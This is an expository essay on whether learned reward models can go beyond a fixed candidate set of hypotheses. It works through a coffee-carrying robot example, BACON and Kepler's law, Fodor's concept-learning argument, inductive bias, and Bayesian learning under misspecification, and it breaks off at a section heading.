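# Can learned reward models generalise beyond a fixed set of candidate hypotheses?

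## What a reward model can represent, and what going beyond it would mean

A reward model is a learned function that scores a situation, a sequence of actions or a written answer. Its designers want it to give higher scores to outcomes people like more. They train the function because nobody can write the scoring rule by hand for most real tasks. A robot can plan its movements to maximise the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT, developers adjust a language model until its answers score well. Both methods optimise for whatever the function scores highly, including outcomes it scores highly by mistake.

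The designers of a reward model choose its inputs and the shape its scoring function may have. Those choices fix the set of functions that learning could return, which the technical literature calls the hypothesis space and which can more plainly be called the candidate set. Learning picks a function from this set that fits what people have done or said. A problem arises when the function people have in mind is not in the set, because learning cannot return it.

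### Demonstrations and comparisons

Most of the data are demonstrations or pairwise preferences. In a demonstration, a person does the task and the learner looks for a reward function that would make her behaviour sensible. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000) framed in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In a pairwise preference, a person picks the better of two outcomes. Developers of language models mostly use pairwise preferences between two answers to the same prompt.

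Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both comparisons and demonstrations as choices from a set of options. A comparison shows the person two options, while a demonstrator chooses from all the paths she could have taken, without being shown a list. Someone who shoves a robot's arm has likewise chosen one push from all those available to her. The same model of how people choose can therefore be used for all three.

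### The linear form

The simplest reward model is a weighted sum:

$$R(s) = w \cdot \varphi(s) = w_1\varphi_1(s) + w_2\varphi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\varphi_k(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state, meaning the current situation. Each feature $\varphi_i(s)$ is a measurable property of the state, such as a distance or a speed. Each weight $w_i$ is positive if more of that property is better, negative if it is worse, and zero if it does not matter. The score of a whole movement is the sum of the scores of the states along it. The designer supplies $\varphi$, and learning only sets $w$. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) explicitly assumes that the expert's unknown reward is a linear combination of known features, and says it cannot guarantee recovering the true reward.

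Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, past an open laptop, to a woman on the far side. Its designer has given it two features, the height of the cup above the table ($\varphi_1$) and the distance from the cup to the laptop ($\varphi_2$), both in centimetres. With weights $w = (-1, 2)$, each centimetre of height subtracts one point from the reward and each centimetre of distance from the laptop adds two. The candidate set consists of every possible pair of weights, so it contains infinitely many reward functions, but they all depend only on these two features.

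### From rewards to choices

To learn $w$ from behaviour, the robot needs an assumption about how people's choices depend on what they want. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice model:

$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(c')}}$$

$C$ is the set of options, $c$ is the option the person chose, and $R(c)$ is that option's reward under the weights $w$. $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the option she prefers. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, her probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. With two options, the probability of each choice depends only on $\beta$ and the gap between their rewards. At $\beta = 1$, she picks the better option about 73% of the time when the gap is one point and about 95% when it is three points. At $\beta = 0.1$, a three-point gap gives only 57%.

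The two-option case, with $\beta$ folded into the scores, is the Bradley–Terry model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the basis of the standard reward model for language models. Training adjusts the function to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma\big(R(\text{chosen}) - R(\text{rejected})\big)$ averaged over the pairs, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. A Bayesian learner instead starts with a probability for every candidate and uses the same formula to update it, multiplying each candidate's probability by the probability that the candidate gave to the observed choice.

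People do not quite choose the way the Boltzmann model predicts. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) asked participants to pick a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same picture with two more routes on the right, nearly identical to the one already there. The Boltzmann model counts every route as a separate option, so it predicted that only 23% of them would go left, but 41% did. The model is still used mostly because it is convenient, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard one.

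### A wish that no weights can express

Now the arm swings close to the woman, and she pushes it away because she does not want hot coffee near her. This scenario is based on an experiment with a cup-carrying arm in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018).

Consider two positions of the cup, A and B. Both are 20 cm above the table and 50 cm from the laptop, but A is 15 cm from her chest and B is 60 cm away. (Such pairs are easy to find: the points at a given height and a given distance from the laptop form a circle, and she sits to one side of it.) Then

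$$R(A) = 20w_1 + 50w_2 = R(B)$$

whatever the weights are. She prefers B, and every candidate scores the two as equal. Nor does the fault lie in adding things up. Any function of the two features, however elaborate, receives the same two numbers for A and for B and so must return the same score.

Suppose someone asks her which she prefers, and she says B. Under the Boltzmann model, every candidate gave that answer a probability of one half, so the learner's beliefs about $w$ don't change. Her answer rules out no weights, although, as Jeon and colleagues point out, a comparison ordinarily cuts the space of linear rewards in half, keeping only the weights that favour the chosen option.

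A real push is worse than uninformative, because it seldom leaves the other features alone. Say that hers moves the cup 45 cm further from her and, as the arm gives way, also 5 cm lower. The only change the learner can register is the 5 cm. A common learning rule shifts the weights in the direction of the change in features,

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\text{after}) - \Phi(\text{before})\big)$$

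where $\Phi$ adds up the features along the path and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The weight on height goes down, and the robot carries the next cup closer to the table and just as close to her. Bobu and colleagues describe this same error: the person wants more distance from herself, and the robot learns to move nearer the table. They assumed that the robot could sense where she was. It had the information and lacked the feature.

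### Underdetermined or misspecified

This failure is easily confused with a milder one, underdetermination, in which the true reward is in the candidate set but the data also fit other candidates. Suppose the woman cares only about keeping the cup away from the laptop, and the laptop is on a high shelf during all her demonstrations. A cup carried low is then also far from the laptop, so her demonstrations fit the weights $(-1, 0)$ ("keep it low"), $(0, 1)$ ("keep it away from the laptop"), and many mixtures of the two. If somebody later puts the laptop on the table, a robot that learned "keep it low" may carry the coffee just over the keyboard. The solution is more varied data, such as new demonstrations with the laptop in a different place.

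Some reward functions remain indistinguishable even with infinite data of a given kind. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which ones for demonstrations and comparisons. Much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding a constant to every score leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged, and doubling all the weights doesn't change which path is best. They count ambiguity as harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. The shelf example fails this test once the laptop moves, because reward functions that fit the data then lead to different results.

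The wish about her body is a different matter, because the true reward is not in the set at all. Such a candidate set is misspecified. Moving the laptop does not help, and neither do a thousand more pushes. Keeping track of uncertainty does not help much either, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, explain: such methods take what a person does as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, and never consider whether any of them is. A Bayesian learner's probabilities over the weights always sum to one, which leaves no room for "none of these". (A robot can sometimes get a hint, since her pushes will look clumsy under every setting of the weights.)

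*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses "misspecified" in a second sense, to mean a wrong model of how behaviour follows from reward. The Boltzmann model's trouble with near-identical routes is an example. This fault can occur even when the candidate set is perfect, and correcting it would not have prevented the coffee robot's failure.

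### Neural networks have candidate sets too

Training a neural network on everything the robot senses, instead of on a list of features, widens the candidate set, often enormously, but the set still has limits. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes any finite choice of features as a truncation of the infinite set needed to express every possible reward, and notes that this limit holds whether the function on top of those features is a weighted sum or a neural network. With raw input, the limit is what the sensors record. If the camera never shows the woman, and nothing else in the input depends on where she is, two scenes that differ only in her position still get the same score.

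The architecture restricts the set as well. In the usual reward model for text, as Lambert describes it, a small linear layer turns a language model's internal state at the last token of the answer into a single number. This is $w \cdot \varphi$ again, but the features are now the thousands of numbers in the internal state. Training can change these features along with the weights, which makes the model more flexible than the coffee robot. But the function's only inputs are still the prompt and the answer, so if two readers disagree about the same answer and the text doesn't identify the reader, a single score cannot match both of their judgements.

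Training determines what a network learns out of all that it could represent. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the distinctions a reward model can learn depend on whether its preference labels come from ordinary annotators, experts, other AI systems or automatic checks. A network with ample capacity to represent distance from a person's body may never learn to do so, because no comparison in its data depended on that distance.

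A wider set also contains more functions that fit any given data, so a case that was misspecified tends to become underdetermined instead. In an example from Bobu and colleagues, a person demonstrates keeping a cup away from a laptop, and a network trained on the raw state could equally learn that she wants the cup upright or likes curved paths. An inductive bias, rather than the data, has to determine which explanation the network picks. Misspecification also becomes harder to notice, since a rich enough set will contain some tolerable explanation for almost any single push.

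### Four degrees of going further

Claims that a reward model has "generalised" cover several quite different achievements.

The most limited form of generalisation is reweighting, in which the learner finds new weights for the features it was given. If this woman worries more about the laptop than about height, the learner raises $w_2$. We can test this by moving the laptop and the cup to places that did not occur in training and checking whether the model predicts her choices. Passing this test is useful, but a model can pass using only the original list of features.

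Recombination builds composite features out of supplied ones. Suppose she accepts a high cup and a cup near the laptop, but objects to a cup that is both high and near, where a spill would splash. No weights on the two original features can represent these preferences. If she does not care about nearness when the cup is low, the laptop weight must be zero. If she does not care about height when the cup is far away, the height weight must also be zero. The high, near cup then scores the same as all the others. A learner that can form the conjunction "high and near" can represent her objection. As Bobu and colleagues recount, Levine and colleagues built a method of this type in 2010, which forms logical conjunctions of simple hand-made features. The test is to give the learner comparisons that no weighted sum of the original features could satisfy together, then try it on new heights and distances.

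A learner has a new feature when it computes something from the sensed state that its own rules could not have built from the supplied features. For example, the robot senses the positions of both the woman and the cup, but the cup's distance from her body cannot be calculated from height and laptop distance alone. Comparing positions A and B tests for a new feature, because a model with only the old features must score them equally. One that reliably prefers B has therefore learned something new. The test should also seat the woman somewhere she never sat during training, since otherwise a model that had only learned to avoid one patch of the table would pass.

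A new variable is a quantity that the existing inputs do not record. For example, she may mind the cup coming close only when the coffee is hot, but the robot cannot sense temperature. If two scenes have identical recordings, one with hot coffee and one with cold, every function of those recordings gives them the same score. No learning method can separate them unless someone adds a thermometer or the robot asks. If the camera picks up steam, the recordings differ, and a model that used the steam to tell the cups apart would have found a new feature, not a new variable.

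Whether a feature is new or a recombination of existing ones depends on the learner. If the coffee robot has the coordinates of the cup and of the woman, along with the rules of arithmetic, then distance from her body is a recombination. A claim of novelty therefore means little without a description of what the system received and what it could build from that. A network trained on raw images has no list of starting features to compare against, and anything it computes is trivially something its own rules could build. Evidence of novelty for such a network has to come from tests on situations, people or criteria that were held out of training.

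## Whether choosing among supplied features is induction

When the coffee robot learns weights for height and laptop distance, it picks one function from a set that its designer drew up. People were arguing about whether this counts as induction long before anyone trained a reward model. Some think the real discovery lies in drawing up the set. Others reply that every learner, including a human, must start from some set or ranking of possibilities, because otherwise it could not generalise. Both arguments are good, but they address different questions.

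### BACON and the two columns

From the late 1970s, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues wrote a series of programs called BACON that look for laws in tables of numbers. BACON's best-known result is Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun ($D$) to the time it takes to complete an orbit ($P$). The program starts with those two columns and applies three rules. If a column is constant, it reports a law. If two columns rise together, it adds a column for their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it adds a column for their product.

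Three planets are enough to follow the steps, with distances in multiples of the Earth's and periods in years:

| Planet | $D$ | $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

$D$ and $P$ rise together, so the program divides $D$ by $P$. The ratio $D/P$ falls as $D$ rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets $D^2/P$. This product rises as $D/P$ falls, so the program multiplies them and gets $D^3/P^2$, which is constant.

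Nobody gave the program a column for $D^3/P^2$, so it had to recombine features, not just reweight them. The difference is smaller than it seems, though, because if someone had entered the logarithms of distance and period, the law would be $3\log D - 2\log P = \text{constant}$, a weighted sum that a learner could have found by only setting weights.

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, object that programs like BACON start from representations that people coded by hand. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them. He tried to explain the spacing of the planets by nesting the five regular solids inside one another, and he looked for musical intervals in their motions. A program given only two clean columns of data, both relevant, doesn't have to do most of that searching. Chalmers and colleagues also reject the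 reply that a separate "representation module" could prepare the columns and leave BACON to model the later stage, arguing that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thinking even in principle.

Their criticism needs some qualification for the later programs. From a table that recorded only which battery and wire were in a circuit and how much current flowed, BACON.4 could assign each wire a number that behaves like its conductance, which was not in the table. But a person had still chosen what to record, including the identity of the wire and leaving out details such as the colour of the bench.

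So the objection shows that people did a large part of the work before the program ran, but it doesn't show whether the program's own part was induction. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, had an argument that, if sound, would show it was not.

### Fodor's circle

Fodor objected to psychologists' standard explanation of concept learning. In a typical experiment, people see shapes that vary in size and colour and work out that a "dax" is anything small or red. According to the standard explanation, they form hypotheses from concepts they already have and test them against the examples. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, trace how Fodor's objection changed over more than thirty years.

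In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that testing hypotheses cannot increase a learner's expressive power, the range of things her mind can represent. If a hypothesis she accepts combines concepts she already had, she could express it before the test. If it involves a new basic concept, she needed that concept to state the hypothesis, so she had it already. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to programming, where no program written in Python lets Python express something it could not express before.

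The same point holds for a Bayesian learner, and there it is a matter of arithmetic:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h' \in H} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis, $d$ the data and $H$ the candidate set. The data shift probability among the hypotheses in $H$. A hypothesis with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the data, and one outside $H$ does not appear in the formula. Fodor therefore called the process "belief fixation" and denied that it was concept learning.

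By 2008 he had gone further and concluded that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused". Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, sets out the later argument as a chain of steps, which run roughly like this:

1. To learn a concept by testing hypotheses, a person must consider a hypothesis that involves it.
2. Anyone who considers such a hypothesis is able to think thoughts that involve the concept.
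3. Anyone able to think such thoughts already has the concept.
4. Nobody can learn a concept that she already has.
5. So nobody learns a concept by testing hypotheses.

Fodor added that concept learning could not work in any other way. He allowed that someone might acquire a concept through brain surgery or a blow to the head, but he did not count that as learning, because the experience gives no evidence about what the concept applies to. By this standard, the coffee robot does not learn the concept "distance from the woman" when an engineer adds it to the robot's list of features.

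For a reward model with a fixed candidate set, the 1975 claim about expressive power is true almost by definition. The 2008 claim is far more ambitious and depends on what it takes to *have* a concept. A reply can refute the 2008 claim without refuting the 1975 one.

### Ways out of the circle

Deigan replies that considering a hypothesis does not imply having the ability to think it, because doing something once does not show that a person has the ability to do it. In one example, Cindy shakes a bag of 10,000 numbered balls, draws one at random and gets number 58. She never had the ability to draw that ball, and if she tried again she would almost certainly fail. Deigan argues that a learner can reach a hypothesis in the same way. Many computational models of learning build a hypothesis at random rather than listing every one. They check it against the data, change a random part, check again,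 and tend to keep the version that fits better.

Deigan applies this to a model by Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2012) of how children learn about magnets. A child begins with a theory that has two kinds of object: magnets, which attract each other, and everything else. A random change to the theory adds a third kind, objects that magnets attract but that do not attract each other. The new theory predicts the child's observations better, so it replaces the old one, and later guesses start from it. According to Deigan, the child can reliably think of things as magnetic only after this replacement. She gained that ability by testing a hypothesis that she could not have produced at will.

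One might object that the child could not sample theories unless they were all in its head from the start. Deigan answers that the learner builds each theory when it is needed, as a speaker can produce an English sentence that she never stored. That seems right about storage, but the grammar that generates the theories already included a rule for adding new predicates. Without that rule, no amount of sampling would have produced the third kind of object. Ullman and his co-authors concede that in one sense the learner starts with every law and concept it will need. Random sampling over the coffee robot's weights can likewise give $(-1, 2)$ or $(0.3, 7)$, but never a function of where the woman is sitting. Deigan has a good answer to the 2008 argument, but it does not remove the limit on expressive power.

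Margolis and Laurence (2011) argue in *Learning Matters* that the evidence for a concept can come before the concept is complete, so learning by testing need not be circular. In their example, a dancer watches her class perform a Scottish country dance and corrects her idea of the sequence move by move. On the last viewing she notices the one move she had missed. At that moment she is already sure of the whole sequence, although she has not yet put it together in her mind. They also deny that learning has to involve testing. Someone who sees a black swan for the first time simply forms the concept of a black swan, and someone who hears a friend describe a recipe can represent all its steps without checking rival recipes.

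In all of these cases, a person builds a complex concept from parts they already had. It is harder to explain how someone acquires a concept with no such parts. In their earlier paper *Radical Concept Nativism*, Laurence and Margolis complained that previous replies to Fodor had not explained where new basic concepts come from. They illustrate their own explanation with the concept of a zebra. A child who meets zebras records how they look and move and attaches this record to a new mental symbol. She also assumes that animals of a kind share some hidden nature, so if she learns that one of them is a painted horse, she takes back the label. Together the record and the assumption keep the symbol tied to zebras. She needs a general method for making such symbols beforehand, but she doesn't need an innate zebra concept or a definition of a zebra in terms she already had. The same method would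 have given her a lion concept had she met lions.

The coffee robot senses where the woman is, just as the child sees the stripes, but it has no comparable method for turning what it senses into an additional feature. Margolis and Laurence therefore describe what a learner would need to get a new feature from its own experience. Their method does not remove the limit on expressive power either, since it determines which symbols a learner can form, but that limit is much wider than a list of two features.

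Fodor thought neural networks offered nothing new, although they might seem to be a clear case of learners that make their own features. He posed a dilemma for the claim, made by people who work on such networks, that concepts are "distributed" over many units. If the units stand for neurons, he argued, the claim only describes how the brain carries out a psychological process. If each unit represents something, the network builds new concepts out of old ones, as in the theories he had already rejected. Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, argues that Fodor left out the possibility that the units represent nothing before training. For example, one network for classifying colours takes twelve measurements of reflected light and writes each as an eight-digit binary number, with one digit per input unit. A single digit from the middle of a binary number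 correlates with several properties of the colour without representing any.

Shea's main example is NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in 1987 to turn English spelling into pronunciation. Before training, the states of its hidden layer (the units between input and output) formed no relevant groups, but afterwards they fell into two regions, one for vowels and one for consonants. Nobody had given the network "vowel" as an input feature. On Shea's account, training made a representation out of parts that merely correlated with things, without reasoning from old concepts to the new one.

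This matters for reward models because it shows that a network can come to use a feature its designer did not list. However, the correct pronunciations used in training already treated vowels and consonants differently, so the data favoured separating them. Rule and Piantadosi also note that Fodor's point about expressive power applies to networks, since their architecture fixes a candidate set too. NETtalk began to use a distinction it had not been using, but the range of distinctions available to it stayed the same.

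### What a learner could express and what it can use

Rule and Piantadosi agree with Fodor that learning cannot extend a person's expressive power, but for a different reason. They think people already have all the expressive power there is. A Turing-universal system can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, and some very simple systems are universal. One of them, Rule 110, consists of a row of black and white squares and eight rules for updating them. People can learn such systems and reason about them, so Rule and Piantadosi conclude that human minds are universal too. If concepts are computations, then a person could in principle express any concept.

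In practice, a mind has limited time and memory. If it can combine at most five symbols at once, it cannot express a concept that takes six. But if it first builds two groups of three and names each group, it can express the same concept with two symbols. Psychologists call this chunking. Through ordinary learning, it lets the learner express concepts they could not express before. Fodor knew about such limits but considered them theoretically uninteresting. Rule and Piantadosi reply that he was describing a mind with weak building blocks and unlimited resources, whereas people have universal building blocks and tight limits.

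The coffee robot is much closer to the mind Fodor described. Its building blocks are two features and addition, so no amount of computing time would let it represent a preference about the woman's body. His argument may fail for people and still succeed for a linear reward model. A learner that can write arbitrary programs over what it senses is closer to the human case, but such universal candidate sets have their own mathematical difficulties. Universality also doesn't supply a new variable, so if hot and cold coffee give identical recordings, a universal machine cannot tell them apart either.

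Rule and Piantadosi go on to replace the yes-or-no question of whether someone has a concept with a measure:

$$\text{degree of possession of } c = T(c) - R(c)$$

$T(c)$ is the number of bits needed to specify the concept $c$ in full, and $R(c)$ is how many of those bits the learner still has to get from outside. They illustrate this with word processors that produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which holds about 587,000 bits. With an ordinary keyboard, the typist must supply nearly all of those bits. With one unlabelled button per chapter, the user only has to press the nineteen buttons in the right order, which takes about 57 bits. With one button for each of some 4,850 sentences, the order takes about 52,000 bits. (They give 36,316, but that figure uses the natural logarithm. In bits, the program supplies about 91% of the text's information, not the 94% they report.) All three programs can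 produce exactly the same texts, and they differ only in how much information the user must supply.

This is an attractive description of learning because it explains how someone can gain a concept that she could always in principle have formed, but it is too generous as a test of novelty. It counts any drop in the information a learner still needs as partly acquiring the concept, even when the drop comes from the belief fixation that Fodor dismissed. A robot that raises its weight on laptop distance would then be acquiring a concept by degrees. In the coffee robot example, $R(c)$ is finite for a wish about the laptop and falls with each push. The measure separates this case from a wish about the person's body only because $R(c)$ is infinite there, since no amount of data would lead the robot to that wish.

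### Why no learner can keep every possibility open

*Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997), shows what happens when we try to avoid these problems by removing the limit on the set of hypotheses. The task is to learn on which days a man named Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport. Six attributes describe each day. The sky has three possible values, and the air temperature, humidity, wind, water and forecast have two each, which makes $3 \times 2^5 = 96$ possible days.

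Mitchell's first learner is limited to conjunctions, such as "sunny and warm, whatever the rest". Each rule either requires a particular value for an attribute or allows any value, which gives $4 \times 3^5 = 972$ rules. Adding the rule that Aldo never enjoys himself makes 973. An unrestricted learner can choose any of the $2^{96}$ ways of sorting the 96 days into good and bad, which is about $8 \times 10^{28}$.

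Mitchell shows this first learner four days, three that Aldo enjoys and one that he doesn't. Six of the 973 conjunctions fit all four. These six agree about some days that the learner has never seen. For example, they all predict that Aldo will enjoy a sunny, warm day with normal humidity, strong wind, cool water and a changing forecast. On other days they split three against three, and the learner can detect from the split that its examples don't settle the answer.

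Given the same four days, the unrestricted learner would still have $2^{92}$ sortings that fit. For any unseen day, each sorting that classifies it as good can be paired with one that classifies it as bad and agrees about every other day. If one sorting in a pair fits the four examples, so does the other, so exactly half the remaining candidates classify the unseen day as good and half as bad. This remains true however many days the learner has seen, so it can classify only the days it was told about.

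A reward model can be equally unrestricted. Suppose the coffee robot drops its two features and gives every position of the cup its own score, unrelated to those of nearby positions. The candidate set now includes every possible wish about the cup's position, including the wish about her body. When she says she prefers position B to position A, the robot raises the score of B and lowers that of A, but it learns nothing about a point one centimetre from B.

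The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this result. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learning method has the same expected error on cases outside its training data, averaged over all possible target functions with equal weight. In Aldo's case that error is one half for a sophisticated method, a coin toss, and a method that always predicts the opposite of the sophisticated one. The result shows that a method's success comes from how well its assumptions match the world. Because it depends on the equal weighting, it does not show that methods perform equally well in the actual world, where similar days tend to suit Aldo equally well.

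Mitchell defines inductive bias in this spirit. A learner's bias is the smallest set of assumptions $B$ that would turn its predictions into logical consequences:

$$(B \wedge D \wedge x) \vdash L(x, D)$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $x$ a new case, $L(x, D)$ the learner's prediction for it, and $\vdash$ means "logically implies". For a learner that predicts only when all its remaining candidates agree, $B$ is the single assumption that the candidate set contains the right answer. Given $B$, everything the learner does is deduction.

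The predictions of any learner that generalises follow deductively once its assumptions are added to its data. A physicist's predictions, for example, follow from her data and her assumptions together. Choosing among supplied features can therefore still count as induction even though the uncertain step lies in a premise that the designer supplied, because a rule that disqualified learners for having such assumptions would exclude every case of induction.

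The assumption can be false. Suppose Aldo likes sunny days and cloudy days but not rainy ones. After one example of each, with the other attributes the same, no conjunction fits, so the learner has no candidate left and a clear signal that something is wrong. A robot that uses the Boltzmann choice model never gets such a clear signal. The model gives every choice some probability under every candidate, so even a person's strangest push only makes some weights less probable than others, without ruling any out.

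A learner can also keep all $2^{96}$ rules but rank them instead of treating them equally, for example by preferring rules with shorter descriptions. It would try "sunny" before "sunny or cloudy" and move to the longer rule when a cloudy day turned out well. So a learner with a ranking does not strictly need a restricted set such as the 973 rules. But the length of a rule's description depends on the vocabulary used to write it.

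### Grue, and the best of a bad lot

Nelson Goodman illustrated that dependence in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some future date, say the start of 2040, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses disagree about the colour of emeralds first examined after that date.

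Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words we start with. We need a date to define "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue". Goodman showed that the reverse is also true by introducing "bleen", which means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2040, and otherwise bleen". Neither logic nor the data favours our vocabulary. Goodman proposed that we rely on predicates that are entrenched, meaning that they have a long record of use in past predictions.

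One could easily define a grue-like feature for the coffee robot as distance from the woman until Friday and closeness to her from then on. Every push she has made up to Thursday supports a high weight on this feature. No designer would list it, because the list reflects the designer's judgement, made before the robot saw any data, about which regularities will continue. A learner that ranks programs by length also depends on a prior judgement, in its case the choice of language. Rule and Piantadosi note that switching from one universal language to another changes the measured information in a concept by at most a constant. The constant does not depend on the concept, but it can be large, and a robot that learns from a dozen pushes may never gather enough data to outweigh it.

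Goodman's riddle concerns how a learner ranks its candidate hypotheses. Bas van Fraassen raised a problem about which candidates it has in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), where he criticised inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever available theory explains the evidence best. He argued that this theory may only be the best of a bad lot, so to believe it we need a further reason to think that the true theory is among those we considered.

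In the terms of a Bayesian reward learner, the probability of a particular reward function $h$ in the candidate set $H$ is

$$P(h \mid d) = P(h \mid d, H)\; P(H \mid d)$$

where $P(H \mid d)$ is the probability that the set contains the right function at all. The learner computes only the first factor. It might be 99% confident in one pair of weights, but if there is just one chance in ten that her wishes depend on height and laptop distance alone, the true figure is below 10%. Adding a candidate called "something else" is not a simple repair. To update it, the learner would have to know how probable her push was if she wanted something else, and "something else" does not specify a number.

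Defenders of inference to the best explanation usually reply that scientists' background knowledge makes it likely that a good theory is among those they consider. This reply can work for a reward model too, but it then depends on the designer's background knowledge. The reply is strong for a thermostat and weak for a robot that moves around people, who may care about things nobody thought to measure.

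### Uranus and Dione

Kepler's law shows how a learner can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Uranus is about 19.19 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. With $D^3/P^2 = 1$, it should take $19.19^{1.5} \approx 84$ years to orbit the Sun, and it does. William Herschel discovered the planet in 1781, a century and a half after Kepler's death. A program that finds the law in a table of the planets known before then has reached a true conclusion about a planet that was not in the table. This is induction, even though people chose the columns.

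The Moon orbits the Earth at about 384,000 km and takes 27.3 days, while Dione orbits Saturn at about 377,000 km and takes 2.7 days. The distances are nearly equal but the periods differ by a factor of ten, so a law based only on distance would be badly wrong about at least one of them. The missing quantity is the mass of the body at the centre. BACON could not have found it in the table of planets, because every planet in the table orbits the same Sun. More planets would not have shown that anything was missing, because the law fits them too.

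Tests of reward models can have the same weakness. If the woman sits in the same chair in every training and test scene, a robot can predict her choices in many new scenes using features that leave her out. Exposing this omission requires a pair of cases like the two moons or cup positions A and B.

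## What the mathematics says when the true reward is missing

A Bayesian learner keeps updating even when all of its candidates are false. With enough data, it becomes nearly certain of whichever candidate predicts the data best.

### Near-certainty about a false candidate

Suppose a robot offers someone the same choice between A and B again and again. It has two candidate reward functions, each with a prior probability of one half. Under the first she picks A with probability 0.4, and under the second with probability 0.7. In fact she has no preference and picks A half the time. After 100 choices, 50 for each option, the odds in favour of the first candidate are

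$$\frac{0.4^{50}\times 0.6^{50}}{0.7^{50}\times 0.3^{50}} = \left(\frac{0.24}{0.21}\right)^{50} \approx 790$$

to 1, so the learner gives it a probability of 99.9%. After 1,000 choices, split evenly, the odds are about $10^{29}$ to 1. The candidate is as false as it was at the start.

What decides the winner is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a choice between two options is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

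Here $p$ is the true probability of choosing A and $q$ is the candidate's. The divergence measures how much worse the candidate predicts than the truth would, on average per choice. It is 0.020 for the first candidate and 0.087 for the second. The difference of about 0.067 per choice adds up to 6.68 over 100 choices, which is the logarithm of those odds of 790.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the learner's probability ends up confined to a particular set of candidates, even if every candidate is false. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the probability concentrates around the candidates with the smallest divergence from the truth. Their theorem requires that the prior put enough probability near the best candidate and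 that the full set of candidates not be too complex.

However, the smallest divergence among the candidates can still be large. If the two candidates had predicted A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.99, the same 100 choices would have given odds of about $10^{48}$ to 1 in favour of 0.9, so the learner would have been far more confident in a much worse candidate.

The best predictor can even have her preference backwards. Go back to the candidates 0.4 and 0.7, and suppose she slightly prefers A and picks it 54% of the time. The candidate at 0.4 still has the smaller divergence. After 1,000 choices, 540 of them for A, the odds are about 17 million to 1 for the reward function on which she prefers B. A robot that maximised this function would give her B every time. (A learner with continuous weights could usually fit any single choice exactly. It runs into this trouble when it sees many different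 choices and no one setting of the weights fits them all.)

Two candidates can also tie. Berk gave an example in which the learner's probabilities never settle, and a simple case shows how that can happen. Suppose a person picks A over B half the time, and the two candidates put the probability of A at 0.3 and 0.7. Each A multiplies the odds for the second candidate by 7/3 and each B divides them by 7/3, so the odds depend only on which option is ahead and by how much. After 10,000 choices, a lead of about 100 either way is typical, which gives odds of roughly $10^{37}$ to 1. But the lead will change sides again and again, so the learner becomes practically certain of one candidate, later of the other, and so on without end. A robot's actions also affect what it sees next, and *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) notes that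 the actions of such learners sometimes fail to settle as well.

Some false assumptions do no harm. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner fitting a curve to noisy measurements can wrongly assume that the noise is normally distributed and still find the right curve, as long as the prior allows for that curve.

### What survives without realisability

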